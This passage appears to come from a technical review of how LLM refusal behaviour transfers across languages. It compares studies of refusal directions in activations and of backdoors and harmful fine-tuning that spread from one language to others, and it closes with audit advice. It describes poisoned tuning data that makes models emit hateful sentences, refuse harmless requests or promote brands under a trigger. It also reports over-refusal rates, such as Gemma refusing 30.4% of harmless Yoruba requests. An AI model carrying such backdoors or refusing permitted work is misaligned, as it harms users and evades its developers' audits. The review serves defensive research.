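Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 works with concepts, and that these lie closer to English words because its pretraining data contained so much more English. They prefer this reading to the idea that the model translates everything into English, thinks in English and translates the result back. In the middle layers, the state lined up only weakly with the vectors for output tokens of any language, so the logit lens could not detect most of its content. Vocabulary also affects whether English appears first. In the repetition task, Chinese words appeared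 as early as their English equivalents, while in the other languages the English words came first. All the Chinese words in the test had a token of their own, compared with only 13% of the Russian ones.

Later research supports parts of both readings. Wang and colleagues cite several studies in which models often rely on English as an intermediate step. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) cites work by Dumas and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues that found meanings shared across languages. That finding fits the idea of common concepts better than the idea of literal translation.

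Wendler and colleagues used only prompts that called for a single word, and none was a harmful request, but their account suggests how refusal could transfer. If requests for a phishing email in German and English activate similar concepts in the middle layers, a refusal triggered by those concepts will work in both languages. It should fail in languages where the model doesn't connect the words to those concepts.

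### The refusal direction

As a formula, the refusal direction (the average state on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones) is

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h(x)$$

Here h(x) is the state at a chosen layer near the end of request x. A state in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 numbers, but two are enough for an invented example:

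| Language | Average state, harmless requests | Average state, harmful requests | Direction r |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | (1, 1) | (5, 1) | (4, 0) |
| German | (1, 4) | (3, 4) | (2, 0) |
| A third language | (2, 6) | (2, 9) | (0, 3) |

Cosine similarity measures whether two directions point the same way, regardless of their length:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

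The English and German directions are parallel, with a similarity of 1. The third language's direction is perpendicular to both, with a similarity of 0. Harmful and harmless requests in the third language still differ clearly, but along a different direction than in English.

Parallel directions don't guarantee equally reliable refusals. Suppose the first number varies by up to 1.5 from its average, and the model refuses when it exceeds 3. For harmful English requests, the number ranges from 3.5 to 6.5, so the model refuses all of them. For harmful German requests, it ranges from 1.5 to 4.5, so the model refuses only about half.

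### Nearly parallel directions, weaker separation

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. They computed the refusal direction in each of 14 languages, using translations of the same English requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the directions were nearly parallel across languages. The similarity was highest in the middle and later layers, around layer 12 in Llama and layers 19 to 23 in Gemma. Experiments that intervene on these directions also support a shared mechanism, at least among languages in which the model already refuses reliably.

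Harmful and harmless requests were harder to tell apart outside English. The silhouette score measures how well two groups separate. For a request whose average distance is a to others in its own group and b to those in the other group, it is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the average over all requests is close to 1 if the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 if they overlap.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
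|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| German | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Thai | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Korean | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that weak separation is a key reason why harmful requests get through in other languages. The comparison between Llama and Gemma supports this conclusion, since Gemma's scores fall much less than Llama's outside English and it refuses more consistently across languages. The scores within Llama, however, don't fit this explanation. Yoruba and Korean have the highest separation of the languages other than English, yet Llama complied with harmful requests more often in these two than in any other language in the table. German has the lowest separation, yet Llama refuses well in German. Wang and colleagues attribute the Yoruba score to the harmful Yoruba requests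 being bunched tightly together, which raises the score even if the two groups are close. They don't give a similar explanation for Korean.

The evidence within each language is better. When Wang and colleagues plotted the states, the harmful requests that the model had not refused lay between the harmless requests and the harmful ones it had refused. The toy example predicts this position for a request that falls just short of the threshold.

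### How much of the English direction survives in four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) reached a much more negative conclusion for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English questions and rewrote them to sound natural in their own communities. The researchers then compared each language's direction with the English one in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

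Their main measure is the retained component, the share of the English direction that is present in another language's direction r_ℓ:

$$\text{retained component} = \frac{r_{en}\cdot r_{\ell}}{r_{en}\cdot r_{en}} \times 100\%$$

In the toy example, German retains (4 × 2) / (4 × 4) = 50%, because its direction is parallel to the English one but half as long. The third language retains 0%. For Llama, the calculation gives 4.73 / 17.32 = 27% in Swahili and −0.24 / 15.23 = −1.6% in Hausa. The negative value means that harm shifts the average state in Hausa very slightly in the opposite direction from English.

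| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | Cosine similarity to English | Retained, literal translations | Retained, localised requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 0.46 | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Twi | 0.12 | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Hausa | −0.03 | −1.6% | −3.7% |
| Amharic | −0.15 | −7.4% | −7.6% |

Swahili does well only in Llama; it retains −7.4% in Mistral and −1.1% in Qwen. Almost every other combination of language and model is below 10%. Oppong and colleagues take this as evidence against a universal representation of harm, at least for these languages.

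A model can still distinguish harmful from harmless requests when the retained component is low. Dividing the retained component by the cosine similarity gives the length of a direction relative to the English one, and in Llama this is between 48% and 59% for all four languages. The average states for harmful and harmless Hausa requests therefore clearly differ, but along a different direction than in English.

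Some of that difference may have nothing to do with harm, because the harmless texts came from a different collection in nearly every language. The English ones came from a dataset of safe and unsafe prompts, the Twi ones from a translation corpus, and the others from collections of instructions. Any difference in subject, length or style between these texts and the harmful questions becomes part of the direction. The choice of collection could easily make a language's direction differ from the English one, but it can't explain everything, since the Hausa and Swahili texts came from the same collection and their results are far apart.

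Localising the wording barely changed the direction. Within each language, the directions for literal and localised requests had a similarity of at least 0.95. This high similarity is less informative than it seems, because the researchers subtracted the same average for harmless requests from both, and some rewrites changed very little. One Swahili rewrite only replaced one word for "fake" with another.

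Oppong and colleagues believe that models often understand a harmful request but fail to connect it to refusal. In their main example, Mistral was asked in Swahili for help finding a buyer for stolen goods and offered to find one. They treat this in the body of the paper as proof that the model clearly understood, but in the note beside the example they describe its understanding as limited.

They also calculated the probability that a model would begin its answer with one of several standard refusals. It averaged about 1%, but a fixed list misses refusals that are worded differently. Across the models, the probability was 3.6% in Hausa and only 0.2% in Swahili, even though Llama retained far more of the English direction in Swahili than in Hausa.

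Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They compared internal states without changing them, so they can't show that a weak English component causes the missing refusals. They also tested only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may represent these languages better. In Amharic, the models split words into many small pieces, which could distort the states before the model begins to compute a refusal.

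### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. They share no languages, and Wang and colleagues claim universality only for languages in which a model already refuses reliably. Yoruba is their only language with as little text as those in the African study, and directions computed from Yoruba requests generalised poorly to other languages.

They also chose their harmful requests differently. Wang and colleagues first gave each request a refusal score, based on the probability p_t of each possible first token t of the answer. If R is the set of tokens that typically begin a refusal in that language, the score is

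$$\text{refusal score} = \log\sum_{t\in R}p_t \;-\; \log\sum_{t\notin R}p_t$$

They dropped harmful requests with a negative score, which meant the model was less likely to open with a refusal than without one. This makes sense for studying what happens when a model refuses, but it excludes the failures to refuse. Oppong and colleagues describe no such filter.

Filtering can change the result considerably, as the toy example shows. Suppose that only two of ten harmful requests in some language trigger a refusal. These two shift the state by (4, 0), as in English, and the other eight shift it by (0, 3). With filtering, the direction is (4, 0), identical to the English one. Without filtering, it is (0.8, 2.4), which has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with the English direction and a retained component of 20%. Both results are correct, because the filtered direction describes the model's refusals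 and the unfiltered one describes its average response to harmful requests.

The choice of layer may also explain part of the disagreement. Oppong and colleagues took their main measurements at layer 16, while similarity in Llama peaked at around layer 12 in Wang and colleagues' results. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) shows that the best layer can vary by language. Ivanova repeated Wang and colleagues' experiment in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on a larger Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. At layer 30, where she extracted the English direction, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to it, with a similarity of about −0.01. But Bashkir was most similar to English at around layers 35 to 40, and Tajik at around layers 20 to 25. Measuring at only one layer can therefore miss a signal that the languages share.

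Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree. Belarusian behaved much like English, with a nearly parallel direction and fairly reliable refusals, whereas Qwen rarely refused in Bashkir or Tajik. Separation scores followed roughly the same order:

| Qwen 2.5 14B | Silhouette score |
|---|---|
| English | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 0.046 |

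These scores fit the weak-separation explanation better than Llama's did. However, Ivanova tested only one model, and she checked the translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi rather than as a native speaker. She was least confident about the Bashkir translations, so poor translation may explain some of the weak separation.

### Harm that the model detects but doesn't act on

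The study by Aziz and colleagues comes closest to settling the dispute. It covers Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B in 23 languages, with the same harmful and harmless requests translated into each. Of these languages, the six with the least text on the web are Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

Aziz and colleagues computed one direction v from ten languages with plenty of text. They then gave every request x a harmfulness score, which shows how far its state lies along that direction:

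$$s(x) = h(x)\cdot v$$

One measure of how well the scores distinguish harm is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with 0.5 being chance. This probability was above 0.85 in most languages, and even the weakest results were far above chance. Some languages had very few refusals even though the scores separated harmful from harmless requests well.

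However, the harmful requests scored lower in the six low-resource languages than in the others. In the toy example, suppose a language has harmless requests that score between −2 and 0 and harmful ones that score between 1 and 3. The two groups don't overlap, so the information about harm is present, but it is too weak to trigger a refusal because no harmful request exceeds the threshold of 3.

For Amharic in Llama, this does conflict with the African study. A retained component of −7.4% means that harmful requests score lower than harmless ones on average along the English direction. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests scored higher in the same model. They used a direction pooled from ten languages and measured it at layer 10 instead of 16, and either difference could contribute to the conflict. Their evidence is stronger on this point because they took harmful and harmless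 requests from the same collections in every language.

But their test may be too easy, because the harmless requests are everyday instructions while many of the harmful ones openly name crimes or weapons. A model could separate the two by recognising a few alarming words in Amharic without understanding what the user wants. Azime and colleagues' paired African scenarios would be a harder test.

The models also wrongly refused some of the 500 harmless requests, and did so more often in Yoruba than in English. Llama refused 0.4% in English and 9.8% in Yoruba, while Gemma refused 2.0% in English and 30.4% in Yoruba. Gemma therefore distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in Yoruba less well than its many refusals suggest.

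### More recognition or more refusals?

If a model can't tell harmful from harmless requests in a language, extra refusal examples will either have little effect or teach it to refuse everything. It needs more text in the language, or pairs of similar requests of which only one is harmful. If it can tell them apart but its response is too weak, a small number of refusal examples mixed with harmless requests should be enough. Wang and colleagues recommend working on the first problem, separating harmful from harmless requests. Oppong and colleagues' results suggest that English refusal examples won't help much in Hausa or Amharic, so a developer would need examples in those languages.

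Aziz and colleagues tried to strengthen the weak response without retraining the model. They built a small classifier from the model's internal states, calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language, and used it to adjust the refusal signal while the model was running. The table shows averages for the six low-resource languages. The last two columns split the harmful requests that the model still didn't refuse into those the classifier missed and those it caught.

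| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Remaining failures: classifier missed the harm | Remaining failures: harm detected, still no refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% → 48% | 5.9% → 6.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70% → 91% | 10.1% → 11.3% | 94% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29% → 63% | 13.5% → 20.2% | 32% | 68% |

Sixty-four examples were enough to fix most of Gemma's failures. Nearly all that remained were requests that the classifier had mislabelled, so better recognition of harm would help Gemma most. In Qwen, most of the remaining failures happened even though the classifier had detected the harm and the method had strengthened the refusal signal. Llama's remaining failures were split equally between these two problems. Llama also depended on the examples in the target language. When Aziz and colleagues calibrated the classifier only on languages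 with plenty of text, Llama refused fewer harmful requests than before, while Gemma still improved.

The true refusal rates are probably somewhat lower than the automated judge's counts, both before and after. Human reviewers checked 600 answers and disagreed with the judge on 45, and in 32 of those the judge had counted a refusal where the reviewers saw none. The model may also detect harm in a request when the classifier misses it, because the classifier uses only a small part of the model's internal state.

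Strengthening the signal also reduced compliance with harmful requests in Ivanova's experiment, but didn't eliminate it. Adding the English direction cut compliance from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. She didn't report how many harmless requests the model then refused, which matters because this method pushes the model towards refusing everything.

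These results come from changing a running model rather than training it, so they only suggest what training on refusal examples would do. Which explanation fits the earlier training results depends on the language. Llama 3.1 probably already recognised harm in Latvian, since English examples restored its refusals there. Llama 2 didn't improve in Kamba, which looks more like a failure to recognise harm.

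A developer can find out which problem a model has before paying for training data. This takes harmful and harmless requests on closely matched subjects, with each request in both English and the target language, and access to the model's internal states at several layers. If the states for harmful and harmless requests overlap at every layer, the model needs to learn more of the language. If they are far apart but the harmful ones score too low, training on refusal examples is cheaper to try. Running this test in Hausa and Twi, and keeping the requests that the model fails to refuse, would also show how much of the low retained component comes from mismatched harmless texts.

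## Unwanted behaviour learned in one language and shown in others

If English examples can make a model refuse in Latvian, bad examples in one language might also make it misbehave in others. Developers often take tuning data from volunteers or public collections and may have nobody who can read all of it. Someone could add harmful examples on purpose, and poor translation can introduce errors.

Unwanted behaviour is hardest to notice when it appears only under a specific condition. Researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a backdoor. Suppose some Indonesian training examples teach a model to refuse any question about a certain bank, while its German examples are all sound. Routine tests find nothing wrong because the model answers everything else normally. If the behaviour carries over to German, the bank's customers who ask in German also get refusals, and inspecting the German data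 won't reveal the cause.

### Altered data in two of twelve languages

*TUBA* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether backdoors planted in some languages carry over to others. The researchers tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B on 5,000 examples in each of 12 languages, and altered some of the Spanish and Indonesian examples only. The altered examples paired requests that met a certain condition with one of four unwanted answers: a fixed hateful sentence, a needless refusal in English, a needless refusal in the language of the request, or an answer that promoted a brand name. The researchers then translated the condition into every language and measured how often requests that met it produced the unwanted answer (the success rate).

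The other ten languages had tuning examples, all of them clean, so this isn't zero-shot transfer in the sense used so far. Those examples evidently gave little protection, probably because none of them paired a request that met the condition with a normal answer.

The most detailed results are for BLOOM, the multilingual model, which went through the same procedure. The table groups the ten clean languages by whether BLOOM had learned them in pretraining.

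| Unwanted behaviour in BLOOM 7.1B | All 12 languages | Ten clean languages | Clean, in pretraining (5) | Clean, not in pretraining (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful sentence | 61.6% | 53.9% | 96.4% | 11.5% |
| Refusal in English | 74.7% | 69.7% | 99.6% | 39.8% |
| Refusal in the request's language | 57.4% | 49.0% | 85.3% | 12.7% |
| Brand name | 58.5% | 50.2% | 99.1% | 1.2% |

The averages across all 12 languages overstate transfer by 5 to 8 points because they include the two altered languages, where the behaviour almost always appeared. They also obscure large differences between languages. The behaviour spread almost completely to English, French, Portuguese, Vietnamese and Chinese, but much less to German, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Thai, which He and colleagues say were missing from BLOOM's pretraining data. Unwanted behaviour, like helpful behaviour, seems to carry over mainly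 to languages the model learned in pretraining.

### Gemma and Llama 3

Gemma averaged about 95% across the 12 languages in three of the scenarios, more than BLOOM. For the models trained mainly on English, the paper reports only averages, but simple arithmetic shows how much the altered languages could have contributed. If a is the mean success rate in the two altered languages and c the mean in the ten clean ones, then

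$$\text{average} = \frac{2a + 10c}{12}$$

Gemma's average of 95% includes the altered languages, but this makes little difference, because the clean languages must average at least 94% even if the rate in the altered ones is 100%. No single clean language can have been below about 40%, so the behaviour must also have spread to the five languages where BLOOM was largely unaffected.

Llama 3 averaged under 12% on the hateful sentence and on refusals in English. These low averages may not reflect resistance to transfer, because the behaviour did not appear reliably even in Spanish and Indonesian. By the same formula, its rate in those two languages could be no higher than 72%, even if its rate in the other languages were zero. The scoring looked for English answers, but Llama 3 mostly produced the hateful sentence or the refusal in the language of the request. Counting those answers too raised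 its success rate significantly, though it stayed below those of Llama 2, BLOOM and Gemma. An audit that looks only for the exact wording used in the altered data could also miss translated answers.

He et al. conclude that more powerful models are more susceptible. Comparisons between models from the same developer give this some support. The average success rate for refusals in the request's language was almost twice as high in the largest BLOOM model tested as in the smallest. When they altered only Chinese data for two OpenAI models, the rate was 88.7% for GPT-3.5 and 99.7% for the newer GPT-4o.

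General ability doesn't predict which model family will be more susceptible, though size may well increase susceptibility within a family. Llama 3 reportedly beats Gemma on several public benchmarks, but it was less affected in most scenarios. Weak ability in other languages is unlikely to be the reason, since Kew and colleagues found Llama 3 8B about as helpful outside English as the much larger Llama 2 70B.

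### A second experiment with less consistent transfer

Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025) found in *Char-mander Buse mBackdoor!* that transfer in Gemma 7B could be almost complete or almost absent. They tuned chat models to label the toxicity of sentences in six languages, and altered the data in one language at a time so that neutral sentences meeting a condition were labelled toxic. They repeated this with three amounts of altered data. The table shows how often the wrong label appeared, averaged across the other five languages.

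| Language with altered data (Gemma 7B) | Smallest amount | Middle amount | Largest amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98.2% | 94.4% | 1.5% |
| Italian | 97.2% | 81.6% | 3.0% |
| Spanish | 71.8% | 94.4% | 0.7% |
| Portuguese | 69.0% | 62.7% | 69.7% |
| German | 9.6% | 64.6% | 3.7% |
| Hindi | 0.9% | 0.9% | 4.0% |
| Average | 57.8% | 66.4% | 13.8% |

The largest amount of altered data produced the least transfer, although the model still gave the wrong label at least 72% of the time in the altered language. The reason isn't clear. Beniwal and colleagues searched over several learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths, so these settings may have differed between columns along with the amount of data. They also don't report repeated runs, and one unusual run could change a row. Shimabucoro and colleagues similarly concluded that no single variable explains ordinary transfer, because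 the effect of each depends on the others.

Beniwal and colleagues report no clear transfer for Llama 3.1 8B. At the middle amount, Llama gave the wrong label in 10.9% of cases outside the altered language, and Aya Expanse 8B, which Cohere built for many languages, did so in only 1.2%. (The averages in the paper's text, 71.6% for Gemma and 18.4% for Llama, include the altered language.) Aya's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that better multilingual models are always more exposed.

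The gap between Gemma and Llama also depended on the condition. Under a different condition, with the largest amount of altered data, transfer averaged 14.5% in Gemma and 15.0% in Llama. Llama's average includes one very high figure, since altering the Portuguese data produced the wrong label in 92.8% of German cases. Transfer between two particular languages can therefore still be high when Llama's average is low.

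Some of the transfer in this experiment may have come from recognising the same characters rather than the same meaning, because the condition was usually identical in every language. He and colleagues, by contrast, translated theirs. Beniwal and colleagues also tried writing the condition in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, and report that the results differed by less than 1%. But in their figures for Gemma with the middle amount of altered English data, the success rate in Hindi was 92.6% for the original version and 0.4% for the Devanagari one.

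The two experiments differ too much to say which gives the better estimate for Gemma. One altered the training data in two languages and measured written answers, while the other altered the data in one language and measured labels. Together they show that a backdoor can spread to languages with clean data, but not how often this would happen in practice.

### Harmful tuning in one language weakens refusals in others

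In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B chat model on a small set of English examples in which the answers comply with dangerous requests. These examples are openly harmful, unlike backdoor data, which teaches a behaviour that appears only under a certain condition. They then tested the model in several languages and counted an answer as harmful only if two automated judges agreed.

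| Language of the harmful request | Harmful answers before tuning | After harmful tuning in English |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1.0% | 58.4% |
| Bengali | 9.5% | 57.4% |
| Arabic | 0.3% | 55.2% |

Tuning the model in other languages also weakened its refusals in languages not used for the tuning. A developer who tested only general ability would have missed the weakened refusals, because the model's scores on a general knowledge exam barely fell after the English tuning, from 66.3 to 65.7 in English and from 42.9 to 41.8 in Hindi.

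How well a change in refusals carries over from English to other languages probably depends more on the starting model than on whether the training adds or removes refusals. The refusals that Shen and colleagues taught Llama 2 in English hardly carried over, but English examples restored refusals in other languages when Krasnodębska and colleagues used a version of Llama 3.1. In that model, the effects of adding refusals and of removing them can both spread across languages.

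Poppi and colleagues argue that unwanted behaviour spreads between languages because refusals in different languages depend on many of the same parameters. Their evidence is strongest for English tuning. The sets of parameters they identified as important for safety in five languages had 97.9% in common after tuning in English, but only 59.5% after French and 57.0% after Hindi. For comparison, the overlap with parameters important for harmless requests was 49.2%, 52.7% and 50.8% respectively. After French or Hindi tuning, the safety overlap was therefore only 6 to 7 percentage points higher than the comparison figure, and other parameters may also have contributed to the spread.

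### Harmless data can also shift refusals

Tuning data can cause unwanted behaviour even when none of it is harmful. For *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 ordinary English examples with the help of a language model, checked that none concerned safety, and translated them into eight languages. They tuned small chat models on one language at a time and gave each model 440 harmful requests, in English and in the tuning language. The table shows compliance rates averaged over three training runs.

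| Model | Tuning language | English requests, before and after | Requests in the tuning language, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | Same test |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | Same test |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
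| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |

Tuning Llama on Hindi made it comply more often in English and less often in Hindi. The drop in Hindi may not mean greater caution, since garbled answers also count as non-compliance. In the larger Gemma 3 4B, English tuning hardly changed compliance in English, but Portuguese tuning quadrupled compliance in Portuguese, which testing only in English would have missed.

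These models are very small and their developers intended them for many languages, so the figures don't apply directly to the first Gemma or Llama 3. Hawkins and colleagues also chose strong training settings. With milder ones, Gemma 3 1B's compliance in English after Portuguese tuning was 36.8% instead of 72.0%. In a smaller check on Llama 3.1 8B with the milder settings, compliance in English rose after tuning on either English or Hindi, but more after English. The order was reversed in the smaller Llama, so the most damaging tuning language may differ between models.

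### What to check in every language

Clean German data doesn't guarantee good behaviour in German, so an auditor has to inspect the tuning data in each language it covers, then test the tuned model in those languages and in languages with no tuning data.

Native speakers should read a random sample from each language separately. If a share p of the examples is faulty, a sample of n contains at least one with probability

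$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 1% of the Indonesian examples are faulty, an auditor who reads 300 at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one faulty example. If the Indonesian examples are pooled with equal numbers from 11 other languages, the same faults make up less than 0.1% of the total, and the auditor would need to read about 3,600 examples for the same chance. The auditor must also recognise the fault. A polite refusal of a reasonable request is easier to overlook than a hateful sentence, so auditors should check whether each refused request deserved refusal. They should also look closely at repeated mentions of a brand.

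Native speakers can also check translations. Those who reviewed a tenth of Hawkins and colleagues' tuning data judged 17% of the Irish sample inaccurate, compared with at most 2% for any other language. They judged only 59% of the Tagalog sample fully accurate, and found smaller errors in most of the rest.

After tuning, the auditor should compare the model with the version from before tuning on the same requests in every language:

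1. Harmful requests show whether refusals have weakened. General knowledge scores can't replace this test, as the Llama 3.1 results show.
2. Harmless requests on a wide range of subjects may reveal needless refusals or inserted names. The auditor should count the behaviour in whatever language it appears, since scoring only English answers made Llama 3 look almost unaffected.
3. Accuracy on ordinary tasks can reveal faulty data in one language. With the largest amount of altered Spanish data, Gemma 7B labelled 52.8% of ordinary Spanish sentences correctly, compared with 76.7% when the altered data was English. At the middle amount, where far more transfer occurred, the gap was only about 8 points, so a normal score proves little.
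4. Requests that mix languages need their own test. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a backdoor that responds only to a particular combination of languages.

The language of a prompt can also trigger unwanted behaviour. *BadLingual* (2025) describes models that give biased or unsafe answers only to people who write in one chosen language, so tests limited to the most widely spoken languages can miss the problem.

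No set of test requests can rule out a backdoor, because the auditor doesn't know what triggers it and may never include the trigger by chance. Records of who supplied and edited the examples in each language are therefore worth keeping. If one contributor's Indonesian examples turn out to be faulty, the developer can find everything else that person supplied, remove it and retrain from a version of the model that never saw it. The developer then needs to test the retrained model in every language again.
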